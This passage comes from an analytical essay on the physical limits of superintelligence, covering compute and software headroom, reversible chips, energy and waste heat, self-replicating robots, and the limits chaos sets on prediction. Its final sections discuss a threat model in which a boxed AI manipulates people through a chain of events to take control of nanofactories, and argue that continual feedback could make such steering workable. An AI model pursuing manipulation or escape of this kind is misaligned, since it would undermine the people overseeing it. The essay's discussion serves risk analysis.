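The last column comes from a companion report, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, in which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced one jump in ability as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

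Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Davidson and colleagues call the same numbers "very rough". Their summary gives 13 orders of magnitude for software, but their main text gives 12.

The possible growth from making more chips is the simplest to estimate. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that their share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the Sun's light would add a further billionfold increase. The chips in Epoch AI's count needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.3 per cent of the world's average electricity generation. This supports the starting share but doesn't test how much energy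 people could really capture.

Forethought uses Landauer's limit, about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule, to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, and Forethought allows 10 to cover some intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) more than its figure of 10¹³ for chips in early 2025. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold.

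Both the current efficiency and the theoretical limit in this calculation need some correction. Epoch AI's count implies about 670 watts per H100 equivalent, or roughly 3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Figures for a whole data centre in a forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, imply 1.3 × 10¹². The gap between current hardware and the limit therefore looks closer to seven orders of magnitude. However, a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. Ten erasures per FLOP would be possible only if the inside of the multiplier were almost entirely reversible. If a multiplication requires 300 erasures instead, the limit falls to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. The two corrections nearly cancel, so six orders of magnitude is a reasonable figure, though for reasons other than Forethought's.

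Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study of AI supercomputers which found that their energy efficiency was improving by a factor of about 1.34 a year. At that rate, the 200-fold improvement would take 18 years, and the full three-million-fold improvement about 50.

### Testing the software figure

Software provides the largest share of the gains on Earth, but the estimate for it has the weakest support. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, because it expects training computation to grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6 learned only as much as a person does, it would have used five orders of magnitude more computation than the person did.

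Forethought doesn't think the brain is the limit either. People spend little of their lives on concentrated study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search under biological constraints. Citing an earlier estimate by Davidson and Houlden, Forethought adds between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude to account for these factors. This brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

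GPT-6 has now been trained, so Forethought's assumption can be checked. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120 days. If each chip can do between 2 and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, depending on the model, and is busy 40 per cent of the time, the run used between 6 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if the faster chips had run constantly, 100,000 of them could not have done much more than 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought's assumption was therefore too high by nearly two orders of magnitude.

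Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run before GPT-6. On 5 December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* reported Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although a commenter noted that the largest could have used more.

The old pattern had already broken. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that each whole-numbered GPT used about a hundred times more computation than the last, until GPT-5. OpenAI had found that it could get more from post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long run of predicting text, than from a bigger first run. Epoch AI thought that GPT-6 would probably return to the old trend. GPT-6 was OpenAI's largest run, but at about 10²⁷ FLOP it used only about 50 times as much computation as GPT-4,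 compared with 10,000 times under the old pattern.

A training run of 10²⁹ FLOP may still come within a few years. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimates that data-centre campuses of one to five gigawatts would support runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take that site almost two years.

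By Forethought's method, a training run of about 10²⁷ leaves three orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and a human learner instead of five, which lowers the total from 12 to about 10, with a range from 7 to 13. The headroom shrinks because AI companies have already used part of it by finding methods that reach a given ability with less computation. This assumes that GPT-6 is about as capable as Forethought expected. Davidson and colleagues describe the same step in terms of the first AI that matches top humans, and people disagree about whether that has arrived. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. If AI needs a much larger run to match the best people in every field, the gap widens again.

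The other inputs are more uncertain than the size of GPT-6. The figure of 10²⁴ assumes a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for thirty years, but published estimates of the brain's rate differ by several orders of magnitude. The figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn so quickly. Forethought could fairly answer that evolution's work resembles research, which people do once, rather than training, which they repeat for each model, but someone would still have to do that research. Nobody has measured the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude that supposedly lie beyond the brain, and they make up more than half of the total.

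Adding the rows of the table also assumes that each gain is available without the others. Some software improvements barely help until the training run is large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computation in a small run but three quarters in a big one. He concedes that this counts against rapid progress from software alone, but guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle it. If he is wrong, some of the software gains will not come until there are more chips.

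### Computing without erasing

Forethought notes that reversible computing could raise the limit on chips, because Landauer's argument does not apply to a computer that erases nothing. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that reversible steps alone can carry out any computation. One building block is the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Sending the three outputs through the same gate again restores the inputs, so no information is lost.

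Reversible computing takes extra memory and time. A program that may not erase its intermediate results has to store them all, and to get the space back it must copy out the answer and then run itself backwards, which roughly doubles the work. The hardware also has to switch gently, because a circuit wastes more energy the faster it moves charge, and slower chips mean that more of them are needed to do the same work in the same time. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* adds that the gates are more complex and take some extra power to run, and that even the clock signal has to be reversible. Correcting errors also uses energy, because each bit the computer discards in the process dissipates the full *kT* ln 2.

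Reversible circuits could save energy long before chips come near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) reports that today's chips use more than a thousand times that minimum for each bit they erase, mostly because transistors need strong signals to be reliable and an ordinary circuit turns the whole signal into heat after using it. A reversible circuit would recover and reuse most of that energy.

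Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in 2021, has made the most public progress in reversible computing. Its test chip, Ice River, is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that swings energy back and forth like a pendulum, according to Michael Frank, who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives "recovery factors" of 1.77 for one circuit on the chip and 1.41 for an adder. These make physical sense if they mean that a conventional circuit would use 1.77 or 1.41 times as much energy, in which case the savings are about 44 and 29 per cent. *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025) gives the company's figure as 50 per cent.

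A saving of half is a useful result for a first chip, but it is only a twofold gain, against the 4,000-fold gain in Fanatical Futurist's headline. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) called Vaire's component promising and said that more demonstrators must follow. Vaire professes a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible within 15 years. Physics permits reversible computing as a way around Landauer's limit, but engineers have barely started on it, and nobody has yet shown a reversible processor doing a commercial job.

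### What more computation buys

If chips became a million times more efficient, thinking would take very little energy. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, a computer at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule could do that work on about 30 millionths of a watt. The 20 watts a human brain uses would run 600,000 such minds. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* adds that machine minds could copy themselves, share experiences and go without sleep, so they might quickly solve a problem that a very large team of good researchers could solve.

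Ability grows much more slowly than computation. If each GPT-sized jump takes a thousand times more effective compute, all 32 of Forethought's orders of magnitude, including those that rely on the Sun's energy, would produce about eleven jumps. That could be an enormous advance, since GPT-2 could barely hold a paragraph together and GPT-4, two jumps later, passed professional exams. But Davidson and colleagues make this conversion conditional on the recent relationship between compute and ability continuing, and that relationship has not been steady. Using figures OpenAI released in November 2026, the blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The products still improved a great deal over that period through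 post-training and reasoning, so how people use computation can matter as much as how much of it they have. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

Operation counts can also be a misleading measure of hardware performance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that the speed at which hardware runs trained models can improve much more than its raw FLOP per second. Designers can achieve this by moving data faster, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for memory.

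The computation that some tasks require grows faster than any computer's capacity can. Even if Lloyd's ultimate laptop could test one 256-bit encryption key with each of its 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, trying every key would take about seven billion billion years, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe. Adding a single bit to the key would double that time, cancelling the gain from using a second laptop.

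## How far could energy use and production grow?

Most of the extra chips in Forethought's estimate depend on capturing far more energy than people use today. So does producing almost anything else, such as steel, in enormous quantities. People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), counting fuel and electricity together. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,000 times as much. But if energy use grew by a steady percentage, it would reach that level within a few centuries, or within a few decades if growth were very fast.

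### How long a factor of 6,000 lasts

If energy use grows by a fraction *g* every year, it takes ln *F* / ln(1 + *g*) years to grow by a factor of *F*. For a factor of 6,000, ln *F* is 8.7. At 2.3 per cent a year, energy use would take 8.7 / 0.0227, or about 380 years, to grow that much. At 30 per cent a year, it would take 8.7 / 0.262, or about 33 years.

Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,360 watts of sunlight. The Earth's cross-section is 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it intercepts about 173,000 terawatts. It reflects 29 per cent of this and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 terawatts.

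Estimates of human energy use vary more. Tom Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) gives 18 terawatts, while Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) gives 12. Starting from 12 terawatts instead of 20 would add only about 22 years at the slower growth rate and two years at the faster one.

The growth rate matters much more. At 1 per cent a year, the gap would last about 870 years. Murphy's 2.3 per cent is not a forecast. He chose it because it multiplies energy use by ten every century and roughly matches growth over the past hundred years. He points out that growth has weakened over the last fifty years, and that it depended on a rising population and a one-time store of fossil fuel. Writers on AI often use 30 per cent a year as a definition of explosive economic growth, not a forecast, but the world's energy use has never grown nearly that fast.

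### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion turns into heat in its brakes and tyres and in the air, and a computer's electricity turns into heat in its chips. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Murphy adds human energy use to the absorbed sunlight and calculates the surface temperature *T* at which the Earth would radiate the total:

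*T* = [(*F*(1 − *α*) + *p*) / 4*σ*]^¼ + 33

Here *F* is the sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, *α* is the share of it that is reflected, *p* is human energy use divided by the area of the Earth's disc, and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The 33 degrees at the end account for the greenhouse effect.

With today's energy use, the formula gives an average surface temperature of about 15 °C, close to the real one. If people released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, it would give 63 °C. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

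Waste heat would become a problem well before that. Releasing 1,200 terawatts, one per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, would warm the planet by about 0.6 °C. Energy use would reach that level in about 180 years if it grew 2.3 per cent a year, and in 16 years if it grew 30 per cent a year.

Waste heat is minor for now. Murphy puts it at a tenth of the energy imbalance behind global warming, which is about one watt per square metre. But he divides the waste heat by the area of the Earth's disc, while the imbalance is an average over the whole surface, which is four times larger. Averaged over the whole surface, 20 terawatts of waste heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, about a twenty-fifth of the imbalance.

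Fusion power would solve the fuel problem, since the sea contains enough deuterium to last for billions of years, but it would still heat the Earth. A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and the electricity it supplies turns into heat wherever people use it. Coal, nuclear fission and sunlight that satellites collect and beam down also add heat. Solar panels on the ground add little, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than reaches the ground.

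People could release more waste heat without warming the planet if they shaded it from sunlight. But even if they blocked all sunlight, they could release only about 120,000 terawatts, which is what the Earth radiates at its present temperature. Removing every greenhouse gas as well would raise the limit to about 200,000 terawatts. They could also carry heat to radiators above the atmosphere, but at that scale it would probably be simpler to put the factories there.

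This is a hard limit on energy use at the Earth's surface, but it leaves a lot of room for growth. Even 1,200 terawatts would give each of today's eight billion people about 150 kilowatts, roughly fifteen times what the average American uses.

### Beyond the Earth

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, three billion times what the Earth absorbs. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,300 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would take about 117 years. Murphy calculates that, at the slower rate, energy use would equal the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after it equalled the Sun's. People could not reach all those stars in time, because light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

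Because nothing can travel faster than light, expansion into space cannot stay exponential indefinitely. Suppose settlers leave home in all directions at a constant speed and use every star they pass. After *t* years they occupy a sphere whose radius is proportional to *t* and whose volume is proportional to *t*³. This growth is polynomial, and its rate falls over time as roughly 3/*t* a year. After 130 years, the sphere can grow by no more than 2.3 per cent a year. After 10,000 years the rate is 0.03 per cent, and the next doubling takes 2,600 years. Faster ships make the sphere bigger at every date but do not change these percentages.

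The expansion of the universe also limits growth. The space between clusters of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so a light signal leaving today could never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, according to Ord's calculations. He calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

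Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far, and so reach a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million. Even that assumes they speed up again from time to time, because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting ship. About three galaxies a year leave the affectable universe, so setting out a million years later would reduce the number within reach by only about 0.02 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be within reach.

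The stars in the affectable universe emit about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light, 33 orders of magnitude more than the power people use now. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 3,300 years, but travellers at the speed of light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies in that region.

Ord calculated his distances by assuming that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The DESI galaxy survey reported hints in 2024 and 2025 that it may be weakening. If it weakened enough to stop the acceleration, the number of reachable galaxies would have no finite limit. Growth would still be polynomial, though, and Ord expects settlers would eventually meet other civilisations or arrive after most matter had decayed.

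A civilisation that can't get more energy could still get more computation out of each joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, and the universe cools as it expands. Ord notes that in 500 billion years the background radiation would be a trillionth as warm as now, so a joule could in principle erase a trillion times as many bits. The computing would have to be extremely slow, and some physicists question whether waiting would help at all. No known hardware could work at such temperatures.

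### Must the economy stop growing too?

If energy use levels off, economic output might still grow, because people also pay for things that need little energy. Murphy accepts that output has so far grown faster than energy use, which economists call decoupling. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year and energy use by about 2 per cent, so the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1 per cent a year. Part of this fall comes from efficiency gains, which have limits. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the highest efficiency that physics allows for white light.

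Murphy then argues that the rest of the decoupling must end as well:

1. Suppose that the use of energy and materials stops growing when physical goods make up half of the economy.
2. If the whole economy keeps growing tenfold every century, the physical half shrinks to 5 per cent of the total after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200.
3. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes.
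4. Nobody can do without them and their supply is fixed, so their price can't fall that far. One rich person could buy them all up and charge more.
5. So the physical share of the economy has a floor, and once it gets there, the rest of the economy has to stop growing too.

*Limits to economic growth* predicts that economic growth will end well within a century of the end of physical growth. The economist Noah Smith had already criticized an earlier version of this argument, a popular blog dialogue between a physicist and an economist, in the Noahpinion post *Murphy's Law*. Economists usually reply that output measures what people value, and value has no fixed energy content. A good film takes no more electricity to show than a bad one, and a better medicine need not be heavier than the one it replaces.

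Both sides can agree that energy use on Earth must stop growing and that a given physical task requires a minimum amount of energy. They disagree about whether the share of income that people spend on physical goods has a floor, and about whether a floor would stop growth.

The history of food is evidence against a high floor. Farming made up more than a third of the American economy in the mid-nineteenth century and makes up about 1 per cent now, although people still need to eat. Murphy could answer that farmers kept producing more food over that time, whereas he assumes a fixed supply of energy. But if energy use levelled off at sixty times today's, growing enough food would take a small part of it.

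Even a firm floor would not end growth by itself. Suppose that people always spend 5 per cent of their income on energy and that the supply never changes. When incomes double, the price of energy doubles, and the other 95 per cent of income can buy twice as much of everything else. The error in step 5 is to treat a fixed quantity of physical goods as a fixed amount of value. Growth would stop only if people ran out of ways to make the other things better or more plentiful with the same energy, and the argument gives no reason to expect that within a century. In his illustration, Murphy caps the non-physical share of the economy at 75 per cent, a number he calls arbitrary. With that cap, the economy could at most double after physical growth ended, but a cap of 99 per cent would let it grow fiftyfold.

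Murphy's argument is stronger over much longer periods. Tenfold growth every century for 10,000 years would multiply the economy by 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10²⁰ times today's world economy. Bekenstein's limit on information also means that a mind of finite size and energy could have only finitely many different experiences. Value can probably keep growing for a long time after energy use has levelled off, but not at a constant percentage for ever.

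### Machines that build machines

Energy use could approach these limits much sooner if production stopped depending on human workers. Today a company that doubles its machines usually needs more people to run them, and the population grows slowly. If robots ran the whole supply chain, as Altman imagines, an economy could use all its output to build copies of itself. Its growth would then depend mainly on how long a full set of machines takes to make another set.

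Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, try to estimate that time. They expect the expansion to begin with AI directing human workers, before capable robots exist. Better-performing workers might double output, better-run firms might triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs might double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, atomic-scale machines take over production, much as in Drexler's plan.

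Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time for autonomous robots in two ways. One compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note prints both figures as billions instead of trillions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) If all that output had been new factories and machines, manufacturers could have duplicated their buildings and equipment in about two years. Human wages and the time it takes to build a complex factory would lengthen this, but running day and night and having AI managers would shorten it. They settle on roughly a year or less.

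This method covers only manufacturing. Factories also need mines, power stations and railways, many of which use more capital per dollar of yearly output. A country's capital is typically worth about three years of its output, although much of that is housing, which robots don't need.

The other method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But robots on that scale would need new factories, and the expense of building them quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method. Another weakness is that it values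 the robots' work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful. Their main text puts the first doubling time at around a year, but the appendix that derives it concludes with "a few years".

They expect later doublings to come faster because production gets cheaper with experience. In the sectors they surveyed, costs usually halved after production had doubled one to five times. They assume robots would follow a similar curve, so the robots' growth rate would double every one to five doublings.

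They also estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet powered humanoid robots using 100 watts each, there could be 10¹⁴ of them, about 12,000 for every person. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids, so reaching that limit would mean growth of nine orders of magnitude, or thirty doublings. The second column of the table gives their estimate of the doubling time at the limit. The third gives the total time for all thirty doublings if the first takes one year.

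| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Doubling time at the end | Total time to fill the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a few days | about 10 years |
| 3 | a few hours | about 6 years |
| 1 | less than a second | about 2 years |

The last row is absurd, which shows how far the method extrapolates experience curves. Fruit flies can double their numbers in about a day and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar use biology as a check and take days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time. If robots could never double faster than rats, the total in the middle row would rise from six years to about eight. The first few doublings take most of the time, so the total depends much more on the estimated starting speed than on the final speed.

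Energy might limit growth to a slower pace. A solar panel today typically takes several months to a year or more to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy that runs on such panels can't double every week. This is a bottleneck rather than a hard limit, since duckweed, a tiny floating plant, runs on sunlight and can double in two or three days. If 10¹⁴ robots ran on fusion instead of sunlight, their waste heat would warm the planet by about 5 °C.

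Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would hold growth back for long, because people have so far found substitutes, and the human body shows that a capable worker can be made mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen. They concede that some other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and delay everything else.

Later estimates agree with the first but are not independent of it. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Davidson and Hadshar had credited him with suggesting their factory method. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources might set.

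Actual production is much further behind. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. Across all types of robot, output doubled about every three years. People run the factories that make these robots, so the figures measure how fast companies can redirect existing industry, not how fast machines can copy themselves. Humanoids also need high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, and Epoch AI finds that current suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the recent pace, production would reach that limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand.

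### What is holding growth back now

Ordinary shortages slow the growth of data centres, even though the industry has plenty of money. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres' electricity use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The total would be about 3 per cent of the 33,600 terawatt-hours that the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* (2026). Data centres would then use an average of 114 gigawatts, or about a millionth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

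The IEA says data-centre growth is limited by delays in connecting to the grid and by shortages of memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. It expects these shortages to last for years and has already lowered its projection to allow for them. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data-centre capacity far exceeds the peak demand the grids can now support, and the IEA says that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". Construction is still moving fast. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts.

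Most of the delay in these bottlenecks comes from building things people already know how to build. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and packaging on a scale of up to six years. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, and transmission work can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026).

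Some of the delay comes from connection rules and how existing lines are used, not from equipment. WAM, the Emirates news agency, reports in *IEA* (2026) that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, including power plants, storage and data centres, are waiting for grid connections. The IEA estimates that more flexible connection rules and better use of existing lines could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it adds that if investment relieves the shortages, data centres could use more electricity after 2030 than it now projects.

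## What could no intelligence predict, and does that limit what it can control?

Even a machine with all the energy and computation it could use would have to predict what its actions will lead to. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson give this idea as one reason people expect a superintelligence to excel at everything. If the world follows regular laws, a cleverer mind should be able to exploit them further.

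Laplace gave his intelligence exact knowledge of the present, which no real observer has. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered how much a small error could matter when he reran part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in a starting value of 0.506 from a printout, although the computer had been using 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

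### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Lorenz's simulation was chaotic, like the atmosphere itself. If the uncertainty at the start is δ, then after a time *t* it is δ*e*^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Solving for the time when that happens gives the prediction horizon:

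*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments reduce the starting error δ, but forecast time depends on δ only logarithmically, so each tenfold reduction adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ. If errors double every day, that is 3.3 days, and adding twenty days would require instruments a million times more accurate. Greater intelligence can remove mistakes in the equations and the arithmetic, but those mistakes act much like extra starting error, so removing them also adds only a little time.

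How much this matters depends on λ. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to grow noticeably, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. An error grows about 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time, 1/λ. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives this time as probably more than 100,000 years for the slow churning of the Earth's mantle, and typically less than a second for chaos in neurons.

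### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the horizon for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks stand in a triangle, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and a gap *L* of 5 centimetres between any two. The ball loses no speed, and the aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks. His calculation follows two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

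1. Both balls hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, which differ by at least *d*/*R*.
2. A ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two paths now diverge by twice that difference.
3. The balls travel at least a distance *L* before they reach the next disk, and by then they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart.

With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it begins at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls started an atom's width apart, one could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, since four bounces multiply an error by at least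 625.

Heninger treats an atom's width as the quantum limit on how precisely the ball's starting position can be known, which is too strict. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more exactly makes its speed less certain, but the effect shrinks as the object gets heavier. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, the principle allows a starting uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. This correction extends the prediction by only about ten bounces. But the ball and the disks consist of vibrating atoms, so the practical limit is probably closer to Heninger's figure.

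From this he argues that someone who cannot predict a system cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos limits what any intelligence can achieve there. Heninger and Johnson likewise argue that once researchers have proved that a system is chaotic, they can conclude that extra intelligence will bring diminishing returns in dealing with it.

### Steering what you cannot foresee

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the calculation is rigorous but irrelevant, because predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. Nobody touches the ball on Heninger's table after launch, so the result covers what an onlooker could foresee but leaves out what a player with flippers could do. Branwen also questioned whether the number 12 mattered to the argument, since Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion about skill from 120 or 1,200.

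Heninger himself describes the best counterexample. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Branwen says the best of them can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue. Heninger takes this as support, since the players are avoiding the part of the table where they cannot plan. He is right about why they do it, but if players can score almost indefinitely by staying out of the chaotic region, the 12-bounce horizon does little to limit skill at pinball.

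Players can also control the ball in the chaotic region if they can intervene often enough. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and a mechanism can nudge it after every bounce. Without the nudges, a forecast from that camera would fail after about three bounces. With them, the error grows to half a millimetre before the mechanism corrects it, and the cycle starts again. The ball could stay between the disks indefinitely, even though the camera is a million times less precise than Heninger's atomic limit. Control theorists have proved that if errors grow fivefold per step, such a mechanism must receive at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information at each step.

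Branwen's main example is nuclear fusion. The plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine, is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without control. Control systems measure it and adjust the magnets thousands of times a second, so they only have to predict its behaviour a tiny fraction of a second ahead. They rely on speed rather than intelligence. Operators still sometimes lose the plasma, in events called disruptions. In another of his examples, a rod standing upright on a pivot, which would normally fall at the slightest disturbance, stays up without any measurement if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough. He concludes that speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can partly replace one another.

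He also argues that instability helps a controller, because a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. On Heninger's table, moving the ball by an atom's width at the start moves it by 2.4 centimetres twelve bounces later. In the 1980s NASA used this kind of sensitivity to send ISEE-3, an old satellite with little fuel left, past the Moon several times and on to a comet with small, well-timed burns. The engineers could do this because they could predict the satellite's path months ahead. Beyond the prediction horizon, nobody can calculate which push leads to which result, so even if the right flap of a butterfly's wings could prevent a hurricane, no one could find out which flap that was.

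So each side is right about a different kind of plan. Heninger's argument holds for plans that someone sets in motion and then leaves alone. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of nanofactories. Chaos makes that plan hopeless for any intelligence, because the outcome of some link would depend on details that nobody could know. An AI that could keep watching and correcting, say through thousands of messages, would not need to foresee the whole chain.

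Branwen's argument holds where the controller can observe the system, act on it quickly and push hard enough. Engineers surrounded the plasma in tokamaks with magnets to make this possible, but nobody has anything similar for hurricanes. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their interventions daily as new errors grew. Branwen suggests disrupting hurricanes early or steering them, and if that proves infeasible, changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. Changing the rules would reduce the damage without controlling the storm, but voters and homeowners would have to accept the change.

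### Are people too chaotic to manipulate?

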